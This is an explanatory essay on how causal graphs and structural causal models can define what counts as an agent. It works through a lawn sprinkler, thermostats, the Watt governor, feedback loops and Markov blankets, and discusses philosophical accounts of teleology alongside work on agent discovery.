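# Defining agents in causal graphs: mechanisms that respond to outcomes and act on earlier variables

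## Causal graphs and the question of what makes a part an agent

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Statisticians and economists use these graphs to work out how a drug affects recovery or how a tax affects an economy. The same graphs can describe a person, an animal, a firm or a learning program pursuing a goal. The modeller then normally labels one variable as a decision and another as its objective, but these labels are assumptions. In a small body of work, researchers try to justify them by asking what must be true of the causal relations in a system for one part of it to be an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) lists seven works that define individual agents with causal or decision-theoretic tools, the earliest from 2018.

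The standard conception in the philosophy of action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes, explains action in terms of intention. The standard theory adds that the agent's mental states cause what the agent does. The causal-graph question does not assume mental states, so one can ask it about a bacterium or a government as well as a person.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposed the first formal causal definition of an agent, gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at reducing the flow of water, but if someone widened the pipe, the rock would stay as it was and water would run past it. By contrast, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a series of introductory posts by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, describes a man whose behaviour is driven by its consequences.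 Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green, and he would probably leave it off if the grass didn't need water.

Only Mr Jones would act differently if the result came about differently. Someone who watched the pipe and the lawn for a week would see little difference between them, because the pipe stays shut, the grass stays green, and in each case the thing responsible is well suited to the result. Causal models exist to handle claims like the one about Mr Jones, which concern what would happen under a change nobody has made yet.

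### Three variables and their equations

Suppose for now that a faulty timer, rather than Mr Jones, runs the sprinkler. Let *S* be 1 on a morning when the sprinkler is on, *W* be 1 if the soil is wet, and *G* be 1 if the grass is green, with each 0 otherwise. The graph is *S* → *W* → *G*. It has no arrow straight from *S* to *G* because the sprinkler affects the grass only through the soil. If the modeller had left out the soil, the graph would have that arrow, because whether a cause counts as direct depends on which other variables are in the set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. The graph is also acyclic, meaning that following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself.

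The arrows show what depends on what, without showing how. A structural causal model fills this in with an equation for each variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and from chance:

- *S* = 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise 0.
- *W* = 1 if the sprinkler is on or it rains, and otherwise 0. Rain comes with probability 0.3, whatever the timer does.
- *G* = *W*.

Under these equations, the grass is always green when the sprinkler is on and green 30% of the time when it is off. Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues use the same figures in *Causality* for a simpler lawn example with no soil variable. Over all mornings, the grass is green with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

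An intervention sets a variable from outside the model. The modeller replaces that variable's equation with the new value and leaves every other equation alone. Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, calls this surgery. His example shows that surgery needs a diagram as well as algebra, because the arrows determine which equation belongs to each variable. A multiplier doubles its input, *Y* = 2*X*, and an adder adds one, *Z* = *Y* + 1. Setting *Y* to 0 removes the first equation, so *Z* becomes 1 and *X* keeps its value. The same equations can be rewritten as *X* = *Y*/2 and *Y* = *Z* − 1. Setting *Y* to 0 now removes the second equation, so *X* becomes 0 and *Z* is left undetermined.

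An intervention on a variable affects only variables downstream of it. If someone keeps the lawn's soil dry with a tarpaulin, which sets *W* to 0, the grass goes brown but the sprinkler still runs on 30% of mornings. The sprinkler also runs on 30% of mornings if someone paints the grass green, which sets *G* to 1. But seeing green grass without intervening is evidence about the sprinkler, and raises the probability that it was on from 30% to 0.3/0.51, or about 59%.

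Painting the lawn sets a value. One can also change a rule, such as how grass responds to soil. A gardener could sow a variety that yellows in wet soil, so that *G* = 1 − *W*, or one that stays green wet or dry, so that *G* = 1 whatever *W* is. Kenton and colleagues use the term soft intervention for replacing a variable's equation with another function, possibly a constant one. The evergreen variety has the same equation as the painted lawn, but the two changes differ in timing. Paint applied after the sprinkler has run comes too late for anyone to respond to it, while a new lawn will still be there the next time someone decides whether to water. Hammond and colleagues make the same point about Mr Jones, who could pick a different watering policy only if someone told him about the change to the grass before he decided.

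### The explanation that has no arrow

Mr Jones now takes the timer's place. He waters every morning, before he knows whether it will rain, so *S* = 1. If green grass is worth 1 to him and the trouble of watering subtracts 0.1, then with ordinary grass, watering is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and not watering is worth 0.3. The table compares what he would do under other rules, if he knew of them, with what a working timer set to switch the sprinkler on every morning would do.

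| Rule in force | Chance of green grass with watering | Chance without | Mr Jones | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grass: *G* = *W* | 1 | 0.3 | waters | on |
| Evergreen variety: *G* = 1 | 1 | 1 | stops | on |
| Variety that yellows when wet: *G* = 1 − *W* | 0 | 0.7 | stops | on |
| Sprinkler hose cut: soil wet only if it rains | 0.3 | 0.3 | stops | on |

As long as the first row holds, Mr Jones and the timer have the same structural causal model. They share the same arrows, the same equation *S* = 1, and the same answer to any question about setting a value on a single morning, so nothing in the model could distinguish one of them as an agent. Once somebody re-sows the lawn, the model is wrong about Mr Jones. Surgery on the equation for *G* leaves *S* = 1 in place, so the model predicts that he will keep watering grass that no longer needs it.

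The arrows run from the watering to the grass, yet we explain why Mr Jones waters by referring to the grass. Philosophers of biology call this the problem of backwards causation. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, uses the example of the kidney, which has to be part of the body before it can filter blood. How can its capacity to filter blood explain why it is there?

Adding an arrow from *G* back to *S* would not help. It would make the graph cyclic, and the arrow would be false, since greening the grass tomorrow has no effect on the sprinkler today. Hammond and colleagues note that this last claim holds only if nobody predicts the intervention.

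Ordinary causal graphs have a more basic limitation than the ban on circular arrows. Pearl's surgery works because the parts of a circuit are independent mechanisms, which can be changed one at a time. If an engineer replaces an "and" gate with an "or" gate, the gates around it work as before. Most causal modelling assumes this independence, which is reasonable for soil, grass and timers. The assumption fails for Mr Jones, because a change to the rule for the grass changes the rule for the sprinkler. An ordinary causal graph cannot show this dependence, because its arrows connect variables and a rule is not one of the variables.

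Adding Mr Jones's belief about what watering does to the graph, with an arrow from the belief to the sprinkler, is an incomplete repair. It puts the cause before the watering, and it seems right as an account of people. It follows one of the two standard answers that Garson describes: when a person exercises for the sake of health, a prior representation of health causes the exercise, and no future event is involved. But the belief gives the right predictions only if it changes when the lawn changes. That requires a link from the rule for the grass to the belief, and the original graph was missing the same kind of link. The modeller must also know in advance that the thing at the tap has beliefs, which is part of what the definition was meant to determine.

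Garson's other standard answer doesn't involve representations. Things of a certain kind are still around to produce an effect because earlier things of that kind produced it. Hearts, for example, pumped blood, which kept animals with hearts alive to breed. The explanation describes a cycle in which nothing later causes anything earlier.

Both answers fit a formula that the philosophers Charles Taylor and Larry Wright developed in the 1960s and 1970s. As Koons (1998) puts it in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, a state *B* occurs for the sake of *G* if *B* tends to bring about *G*, and *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*. Koons reads the second clause as higher-order causation, in which a causal connection is itself one of the causes. This removes most of the mystery about Mr Jones. His watering this morning depends on the fact that watering makes grass green, which was already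 true before he got up, and not on whether the grass turns out green this afternoon.

The causal definition of agency makes this idea testable. It defines an agent as a part of a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects.

"Would" needs a qualification, since an agent cannot adapt to a change it cannot detect. Kenton and colleagues describe a firm that would set a new price if customers became more sensitive to price *and* the firm learned of it. Philosophers had already disagreed about how such information could reach an agent. Ruth Millikan objected to Wright that a truth about what a thing does now cannot cause it to be there now, and that only the past effects of similar things could do so. Koons answers that "things like this tend to bring about that" is a timeless fact about how the world works, and that such facts can be part of causal explanations. Kenton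 and colleagues do not discuss this dispute, but they suggest that an animal might become aware of a changed rule through repeated trials under that rule. The animal would then be learning from past instances, which fits Millikan's view.

### What a definition has to get right

The definition has to exclude the rock, and some alternatives fail to. Laurent Orseau and co-authors proposed in 2018 to treat something as an agent when an objective allows a much shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this test depends only on what the system actually does, so something whose behaviour is optimal by accident may count as an agent. A definition can also include the rock if it allows too many things to count as goals. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything maximises a utility that is the same whatever happens. Calling the rock an agent with that utility leads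 to no false predictions, but no useful ones either. They therefore reserve the term "non-trivial" agent for a mechanism that behaves differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which a rock of fixed size does not do.

Requiring only that a part change when something else changes may still be too weak. If the pipe held a lump of salt instead of the rock, widening the pipe would make the water flow faster and dissolve the lump. The lump would change in response to the pipe, but not in order to block it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes adaptation one of three requirements for what it calls functional agency. The adaptation must maintain or improve performance toward the objective, which rules out the salt.

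Koons discusses a harder case for any definition of this family. Ice in a rock crevice keeps the crevice open, and the open crevice allows the ice to be there. The ice is there partly because of what it does, which satisfies the Taylor–Wright formula. It arguably satisfies the one-sentence definition too, because if ice stopped holding crevices open, there would eventually be less ice in them. Koons excludes the ice by requiring that a thing's functions form a mostly harmonious, mutually supportive whole, as an organism's do. The causal definition has no such requirement and would have to deal with the ice some other way.

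A definition of agents must include people, even when they are mistaken. A man who digs for treasure that doesn't exist clearly has a goal, but his digging has no tendency to bring treasure about, so he fails the first clause of the Taylor–Wright formula. *Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983) contains the objection that Wright's analysis cannot handle impossible goals. A definition in terms of adaptation handles this case better, because the man would stop digging, or dig elsewhere, if he learned what digging in that spot would yield.

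Intuitions differ about things like thermostats, which fall between the rock and the person. For such cases, the reason a definition gives for its answer matters more than the answer itself. The reason Kenton and colleagues give depends on whether one considers the thermostat alone or together with the people who designed it.

That example also raises the last requirement, which is to identify *which part* of the system is the agent. Alex Flint's 2020 account of optimisation, as Kenton and colleagues report it, covers any piece of the world that reliably ends up in one of a few target states. Mr Jones, his sprinkler and his lawn together reliably end up with green grass. But Kenton and colleagues object that the account doesn't specify where the agent stops and its environment begins. This choice affects even the direction of cause and effect, which Pearl illustrates with a drawing by Descartes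 of a person whose eye follows their own hand. If the system under study is the object end of the scene, the movement of the hand changes the angle of the light ray, but if it is the brain end, the light ray moves the hand.

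## Drawing the agent as a loop from later variables to earlier ones

Pearl's two readings of Descartes's drawing are compatible if the hand and the brain take turns. The hand moves, which changes the light reaching the eye; the brain reacts, and the hand moves again. Every arrow points forwards in time, yet the result of one movement helps to determine the next. One can picture any agent as a mechanism that responds to the state at the end of one cycle and sets a variable early in the next. A cycle is one round of a repeated process, in which each variable takes a value once. For example, Mr Jones looks at the lawn in the evening and decides the next morning whether to turn on the sprinkler.

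### From torpedoes to models of the future

The picture of an agent as a loop comes from wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that was central to founding cybernetics, a field that flourished from the late 1940s into the 1960s. In that essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to identify which behaviour has a purpose without looking at what goes on inside the thing that behaves.

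On their account, behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards some final condition. A target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully. A clock does not, although somebody designed it for a purpose, because it runs on without moving towards any final state. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, meaning that the remaining gap between the thing and its goal controls what it does next. An amplifier also feeds some of its output back into itself, but this only adds to the signal and does not correct any error.

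This definition does not require backwards causation. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had a bad reputation chiefly because people took it to mean a cause that comes after its effect. The torpedo's rudder responds to where the target is now, and the later explosion has no influence on it. The definition also covers machines that miss their goal. A machine that corrects too strongly swings past its goal, corrects again and swings further the other way. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have cerebellar disease, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

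Alex Flint's *Feedback is central to agency* extends the idea to agents in general. Flint defines an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour in a way that moves the surrounding system towards a target configuration in a wide variety of environments. Flint compares several ways to build a self-driving car. The designer could hard-code every turn of a known route, but this fails when another vehicle gets in the way. The designer could instead make the car edge left whenever something comes too close on its right, much as a thermostat responds to cold. Or the car could simulate many possible plans and follow one that works. Flint calls the last design a two-level adaptive system, because the search adjusts the plan until it is good and the car then adjusts its driving to the road. But Flint doesn't think sophisticated adaptation requires search. A tree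 puts less growth into a shaded spot and regrows a lost limb, and as far as anyone knows it does this without any internal search.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers the agent's model of consequences essential. His short definition, in MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), equates agency with time travel, because an agent lets later events influence earlier ones. The agent does this by modeling what its actions would lead to and choosing on that basis, not by physically traveling through time. Garrabrant hopes to remove the apparent loop by placing the consequences in the causal order twice, as an abstract model before the choice and as physical events after it.

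Garrabrant also explains why this is hard to draw. When one variable in a causal graph is a coarse version of another, the arrow naturally runs from the detailed version to the coarse one, because the detailed version determines the coarse one, but here the coarse version has to come first. Adding Mr Jones's belief about the lawn as a separate variable avoids this difficulty but still leaves out the link from the rule for the grass to the belief.

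Garrabrant had expressed the idea as a formula in 2018, in *(A → B) → A*. Here *A* is the action and *B* is the outcome. *A* → *B* is a function that gives the outcome of each action, and the whole formula describes something that takes this function as input and returns an action. In causal terms, the action happens because it leads to that outcome, which is close to the Taylor–Wright formula.

Without rain, Mr Jones's lawn, for example, could respond to watering in four ways: it could be green only if watered, green regardless, green only if left dry, or brown regardless. He waters it in the first case and leaves it alone in the other three. A timer that always switches on also follows a rule from cases to actions, but it waters the lawn in all four. With four cases and two actions, no rule can give a different action for each case. Garrabrant derives the general version of this from a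 theorem in category theory, and describes the arrow from *A* → *B* to *A* as "lossy".

The loss of information matters when two agents respond to each other. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, uses chess to introduce the problem. My guess about your next move affects my move, which affects your next move. If each player could respond to everything about the other's response, they could contradict each other. Suppose two people each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If each choice were a perfect response to the other, no pair of choices would be possible. Garrabrant thinks the cycle makes sense only if the arrows lose enough information to prevent such contradictions.

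In *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models* (2020), John Wentworth (johnswentworth) uses the formula in causal graphs. Wentworth draws a cloud around part of the graph to represent a model of that part, and adds an arrow from the cloud to an action inside it. The action depends on the model of the later variables, not on their values, so the arrows between variables never form a cycle. Changing the model in the cloud, for example by an intervention, changes everything downstream of the cloud.

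Adding arrows to an ordinary graph never adds a cloud, but Wentworth suggests that an ordinary graph might behave like one with a cloud when described more coarsely. In his example, many instruments measure the same hidden quantity with small errors, and a detector lights up if one reading is far from the rest. The detector stays dark when nobody interferes, but it usually lights up if someone sets one of the readings by hand. At a coarser level, it therefore responds to a missing arrow between the quantity and an instrument. The detector is still not an agent, because it does nothing to the readings. Wentworth leaves open how to build a part that both detects a change in the model and acts.

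### Hiding the agent, closing the circle or adding time

*Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) uses a heater to compare three ways of including an agent in an ordinary structural causal model. The weather *W* and the heater *H* both affect the room temperature *T*, so the graph is *W* → *T* ← *H*. In the paper's four observations, the room is always warm, and the heater is on in the three cases with bad weather and off in the fourth. The graph implies that the weather and the heater are independent, but in the data they are perfectly correlated, presumably because someone is operating the heater.

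The modeller can leave this person out and treat their choices as part of the noise that determines *H*, so that the heater comes on at random 75% of the time, which is how often the weather is bad. The heater then matches the weather with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, so more than a third of the time it is off in bad weather or on in good weather. Letting the heater's noise depend on the weather's noise could correct some of these mismatches, but the model would still not represent what the person wanted.

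More commonly, modellers add a variable *I* for the person's intention, with arrows *T* → *I* → *H*. The person reads the temperature and sets the heater. This accounts for the match, and it lets the modeller ask which effects of the heater the person cares about. But the heater also affects the temperature, so the arrows form a loop.

Indexing the variables by time makes the graph acyclic again. The intention *I*₁ depends on the earlier temperature *T*₀ and determines the heater setting *H*₁, which affects *T*₁. This is an unrolled graph, with a separate copy of each variable for each time step.

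| Drawing | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hidden in outside noise | How often the heater is on | Why it is on, and what the person reads or wants |
| Intention variable in a circle | What the person reads and aims at | Acyclicity, and the separation between the house and the person |
| Graph unrolled over time | What the person reads and aims at, with no circle | Use on undated data, and the separation between the house and the person |

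The last two rows lose the separation, which counts against treating a person as one more mechanism. Compagno and Zennaro want a model that distinguishes what the house does by itself from what it does with someone at the switch. Their alternative joins a model of each case into a twin model, and it is the only drawing that meets all seven of their requirements.

Of their objections to unrolling, the circle is the most serious. Four undated observations can't be unrolled, which is a problem for someone who has nothing else, but this is a limit of the data and gives no reason to think that the agent acts outside time. A modeller can still get the separation by deleting the intention variable and restoring the heater's old equation, which gives a model of the empty house.

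### What goes wrong in a circle

In an acyclic model, one can compute the variables in order, each from its causes. A cycle has no first variable, so one has to solve all its equations at once, and they may have no solution. To see what can happen, let *x* = *ay* + 1 and *y* = *bx* + 1, and suppose that each variable repeatedly adjusts to the other, starting from 0.

| *a* and *b* | Solution | Repeated adjustment of *x* |
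|---|---|---|
| Both 0.5 | *x* = *y* = 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, … towards 2 |
| Both 2 | *x* = *y* = −1 | 1, 3, 7, 15, … without limit |
| Both 1 | None, since *x* would equal *x* + 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … without limit |

If *a* and *b* are both 1 and the second equation becomes *y* = *x* − 1, the two equations are equivalent and have infinitely many solutions. According to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a linear pair like this has exactly one solution whenever *ab* is not 1, but the adjustments settle on it only if *ab* lies strictly between −1 and 1. The equations in the second row therefore have a solution, but the adjustments never reach it.

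Nonlinear equations can have several separate solutions. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the same noise is compatible with both a positive value and its negative. The paper also shows that an intervention can leave a model with no solution. Its example has three variables and exactly one solution, but setting the third variable to 1 leaves two equations that contradict each other, except by coincidence. This complicates the search for agents, which relies on interventions. Intervening on an acyclic model always leaves a solvable model.

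Circular models are still useful. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) describes a natural way to read their equations, as rules for updating each variable from one time step to the next. A solution is then a state in which the variables stop changing. This reading suits a market or an ecosystem that has settled, or one that researchers measure less often than its fastest loop completes a cycle. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, prefers to put time back into models of physical systems where effects take time to spread, arguing that a circle among variables at one instant is an artefact of leaving time out. Kalinin still accepts circular models at coarser levels of description.

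### A thermostat over three cycles

A thermostat shows what leaving time out can cost. Suppose a room loses 1 degree per cycle, its heater adds 2 degrees when on, and the thermostat switches the heater on whenever the last temperature was below 20. Let *T*ₜ be the temperature at the end of cycle *t*, and let *H*ₜ be 1 if the heater is on in that cycle and 0 if it is off:

- *H*ₜ = 1 if *T*ₜ₋₁ < 20, and otherwise 0.
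- *T*ₜ = *T*ₜ₋₁ − 1 + 2*H*ₜ.

If the modeller drops the time labels, the second equation becomes *T* = *T* − 1 + 2*H*, which requires *H* to be one half. The heater is either on or off, so the circular model has no solution. But the room itself, starting at 17 degrees, warms to 18, 19 and 20, then alternates between 19 and 20. From then on the heater is on in every second cycle, so *H* averages one half over time.

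The unrolled graph for the first three cycles is:

```
T0 -----> T1 -----> T2 -----> T3
  ↘     ↗   ↘     ↗   ↘     ↗
     H1        H2        H3
```

The arrows into *H*₁, *H*₂ and *H*₃ represent the thermostat. Each runs from the last variable of one cycle to the first variable of the next, so they all point forwards in time. Laying the copies on top of each other would make these arrows seem to run backwards, from the temperature to the heater that produced it.

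An intervention confirms that nothing affects the past. Suppose someone opens a door at the end of the third cycle and sets *T*₃ to 15 instead of 20. The first three cycles don't change, but in the fourth the heater stays on when it would have gone off, and the room warms to 16. A timer programmed to go on, on, on, off, on would produce the same temperatures as the thermostat if nobody disturbed the room. But it would switch the heater off in the fourth cycle even if someone had opened the door, and the room would cool to 14. The intervention therefore distinguishes the thermostat from a timer, because the thermostat responds to the temperature. Setting a value on one morning could not distinguish Mr Jones from a timer, because he decided before there was anything to see.

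In a real room time is continuous, and the modeller chooses how long a cycle lasts. If a cycle is too long, the heater may turn on and off several times within it, and a single value of *H* no longer describes what the heater did.

The thermostat is also unusually simple because it has no memory. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) uses a more general form of the loop, called the sensorimotor loop, in which the agent has an internal state. One function maps that state to an action. The environment responds to the action by moving to a new state and producing a sensor reading, and a second function updates the agent's state based on that reading.

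### Loops with no agent in them

A ball released 8 cm from the bottom of a bowl of thick oil might cover half the remaining distance in each cycle, so that it is 4, 2 and then 1 cm away. Its distance at the end of one cycle determines how hard the slope pushes it in the next, and the push determines the new distance. The unrolled graph has the same arrows as the thermostat's, with distance in place of temperature and push in place of heater. The push even shrinks as the error does. Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the ball because they count only active behaviour as purposeful, and the ball supplies none of its own energy.

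That reply doesn't work for predators and prey, which Kalinin lists among the many natural cases of feedback, because foxes and hares supply their own energy. When hares are plentiful, foxes multiply, which reduces the number of hares and then the number of foxes. Each fox may well be an agent, but this cycle isn't evidence of that, and no one would say that the populations aim to rise and fall.

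Two papers propose stricter kinds of loop. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) starts with two systems that affect each other and locates agency in how asymmetric, persistent, selective and functionally organised the interaction is. Asymmetry doesn't exclude the ball, since the bowl affects the ball far more than the ball affects the bowl. The definition would depend mostly on "functionally organised", which is close to what it was supposed to explain. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) is stricter. In its model the agent changes the equation that defines the error, while ordinary feedback reduces the error. A thermostat reduces its distance from 20 degrees but cannot change the target to 18. This excludes the ball and the thermostat, but it would also exclude a chess program that plans very well for a goal it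 can't revise.

The thermostat responds to the temperature, which its own actions help to produce, but not to whether those actions are having any effect. If someone opens a window, so that the room loses 3 degrees per cycle instead of 1, the temperature falls from 17 to 16, 15 and 14 with the heater on throughout. The thermostat would behave the same way if someone disconnected the heater. Mr Jones, by contrast, stops watering when somebody cuts the hose.

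A little memory would change this. Suppose the thermostat counts the cycles in which the heater was on and the room got no warmer, and switches the heater off after three. In the ordinary room it works as before. With the window open, it runs the heater while the room falls to 14, then switches it off. It has adapted to a change in how the heater affects the room, using only temperature readings from one cycle to the next. Kenton and colleagues suggested that an animal might become aware of a changed rule through repeated trials, and the thermostat does a very crude version of the same thing. So feedback can carry the information an agent needs, although most feedback loops don't use it.

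### Control without fixing anything

It is also a mistake to think that a device in a loop controls a variable the way an experimenter does in an intervention. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) argues against this using the Watt governor, which regulates steam engines. If an engine drives several looms and somebody attaches another loom, the engine slows down. The governor has a spindle that turns with the engine and carries two balls on hinged arms. When the engine slows, the arms drop and open a valve that lets in more steam. When it speeds up, the arms swing out and the valve lets in less.

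The governor reliably matches the supply of steam to the engine's load, but the engine settles at a slightly lower speed when the load is heavier. Textbooks commonly describe the governor as keeping the speed constant, though Weinberger points out that their own equations contradict this. The speed has to change because the arms both respond to it and work the valve. They can let in a different amount of steam only by hanging at a different angle, which requires a different speed.

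Now suppose someone intervenes to fix the engine's speed, using an outside motor to turn it at the same rate whatever the load. The arms and valve stay where they are, so the governor no longer adjusts the steam supply to the load. Similarly, if a second heater holds the room at exactly 20 degrees, the thermostat leaves its own heater off in every cycle, however cold it is outside. In the engineer's sense, a device can control a variable only if the variable is free to change, and these interventions hold it fixed.

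Weinberger also doubts that negative feedback makes the governor special, because a bathtub has it too. Suppose water runs in at 10 litres a minute, and the drain lets out 1 litre a minute for each centimetre of depth. The bath settles at 10 cm. If someone widens the drain to let out 2 litres a minute for each centimetre, the outflow jumps to 20 litres a minute, but the level then falls to 5 cm and the outflow returns to 10. The outflow matches the inflow in the long run, much as the steam matches the load. Weinberger finds the governor interesting because of how its makers used this common kind of loop to create a useful relationship between load and steam. On this view, the loop's purpose is what people use it for, and a graph of the engine alone doesn't include those people.

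### Planning once and acting once

A loop isn't enough for agency, and a snake striking at a frog suggests that it isn't necessary either. The strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues, who used this example, wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signal from the goal is necessary at some time. But they also classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. The two statements are consistent only if seeing the frog beforehand counts as the signal. In that case, an arrow runs from the frog's position to the strike, and no arrow is needed from the outcome of one strike to a later strike.

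A defender of the loop could place it in the past, since earlier strikes by the snake and its ancestors may have shaped the snake's aim. The loop could also be inside the planning. In Flint's third car, the search is itself a feedback process that improves a plan by simulating its results before the car moves.

But one can describe an agent with neither. Suppose a tenant rents Mr Jones's house for a single day and wants the grass to be green. A note explains how the sprinkler, the soil and the grass work. The tenant compares the value of watering, 0.9, with the value of not watering, 0.3, waters the lawn and leaves without seeing the result. There were only two options to compare, so the planning involved no gradual improvement. The arrows run from the note to the choice and from the choice to the grass, and none lead back. Yet the tenant is an agent by the causal definition, because the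 tenant wouldn't have watered if the note had described an evergreen variety.

The tenant did learn to read and compare numbers through many rounds of trial and error. Whether that learning supplies the loop depends on the dispute between Millikan and Koons. If past effects determine purpose, as Millikan holds, then every purposeful act has a loop somewhere in its history. If purpose depends instead on how the choice responds to present facts, an exact copy of the tenant, assembled that morning with no history, would have the same purpose in watering. The causal definition fits the second view better, because it depends on what the tenant would do if the facts were different, not on where the ability came from.

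Someone who acts without a loop, however, may keep doing something after it stops being useful. If Mr Jones re-sows the lawn with grass that doesn't need watering and forgets to correct the note, every tenant who follows the note will water the lawn unnecessarily. Mr Jones sees the lawn each evening, so he could find out that it doesn't need watering by skipping a few mornings.

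## Marking off the part that might be an agent

In the examples so far, someone had already labelled the parts. Mr Jones and his lawn were labelled separately, and the arrows into the heater represented the thermostat because the modeller knew there was one. Someone who has only a recording of a few hundred unnamed numbers changing over time has to find the thermostat before asking whether it is an agent.

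Most proposals look for a boundary between the possible agent and its surroundings. A thermostat, for example, affects the room only through the heater and is affected by the room only through its sensor. Someone who knew the sensor reading and the heater setting would learn nothing more about the thermostat's internal state by checking the room. A set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings in this way, like the sensor reading and heater setting here, is called a Markov blanket.

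### A boundary made of probabilities

Let *M* stand for the internal variables, *E* for the external ones and *B* for the candidate boundary. By the definition in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024), *B* is a Markov blanket if

P(*E*, *M* | *B*) = P(*E* | *B*) × P(*M* | *B*).

The bar means "given". An equivalent condition is P(*M* | *B*, *E*) = P(*M* | *B*), so once the boundary *B* is known, the outside *E* adds nothing to predictions about the inside *M*. Researchers who study agents usually split *B* into sensory variables *S*, which carry influence inwards, and active variables *A*, which carry it outwards.

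The arrows in a causal graph determine the Markov blanket of a set of variables. The blanket consists of the variables' direct causes, their direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, as Beck and Ramstead (2025) explain in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*.

A thermostat can be modelled with five variables: whether the room was cold (*T*₀), the sensor reading (*S*), what the memory holds (*M*), the heater switch (*A*), and whether the room is cold afterwards (*T*₁). The graph is *T*₀ → *S* → *M* → *A* → *T*₁, with another arrow from *T*₀ to *T*₁ because a cold room tends to stay cold. The memory's only direct cause is *S*, and its only direct effect is *A*. Since *A* has no other direct cause, the memory's Markov blanket is *S* and *A*.

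To check this with numbers, suppose the room starts cold half the time. The sensor reads the room correctly, the memory copies the sensor correctly, and the switch follows the memory, each with probability 0.9. The table gives the chance that the memory holds "cold".

| What else one knows | If the room was cold | If the room was warm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Sensor reads cold, heater on | 0.99 | 0.99 |
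| Sensor reads cold, heater off | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensor reads warm, heater on | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first row the room is good evidence about the memory. In the other rows it is no evidence at all.

Suppose a householder can also flip the switch by hand. The hand is then another direct cause of *A*. If the heater is on, learning that the householder turned it on makes it less likely that the memory held "cold", so the hand has to join the blanket. But the hand isn't part of the thermostat. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, endorse a distinction between two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is a device for reasoning about a model. A "Friston blanket", named after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is supposed to be a boundary in the world, or close to one, such as the edge of a cell. The hand belongs to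 a Pearl blanket, and we can't infer a physical boundary from that.

The equation also doesn't distinguish inside from outside. It still holds if *E* and *M* trade places, which makes the room an "agent" that senses the heater and acts on the thermometer. Blankets are also very common. The sensor alone has one, made up of *T*₀ and *M*, and Beck and Ramstead point out that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) reports a proof that, as systems gain dimensions, the probability of finding a blanket between two of their parts approaches 1, if one allows "soft" blankets that leak a little. The commentary presents this as a defence of Friston's theory, which requires things to have blankets. But a property that nearly everything has can't distinguish agents from other things.

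### The grasshopper that could jump either way

Blankets might also fail to include the things one is looking for. Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, presented an argument to this effect by Sam Eisenstat. It goes as follows:

1. Start with a causal graph of the physical world, in which each variable describes a small region of space at one moment. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables.
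2. If an agent sits still, or moves along a path known in advance, one can draw a blanket around the regions it will occupy.
3. Agents respond to what happens around them. A grasshopper might jump left or right, depending on what it sees.
4. The region on the left will then contain a grasshopper in some histories and only grass in others. If the blanket encloses both landing places, it encloses some grass as well. If it leaves one out, the grasshopper is sometimes outside it.
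5. Finding out which way the grasshopper jumped doesn't help. A blanket is a fact about the probabilities before anyone knows the values. Once all the values are known, everything is trivially independent of everything else, and any set of variables is a blanket.
6. One could instead build the graph with a variable for "the grasshopper now", wherever it is. But then the modeller has already found the grasshopper.

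John Wentworth replied that this argument only covers what he called structural blankets, which are sets of nodes that cut the graph in two. Under the general definition, a blanket can be any random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another. That variable can be a complicated function of the whole physical state, such as the light and temperature at the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is. It has a value in every history, including those where the grasshopper goes left. Demski accepted this and marked the post as no longer endorsed.

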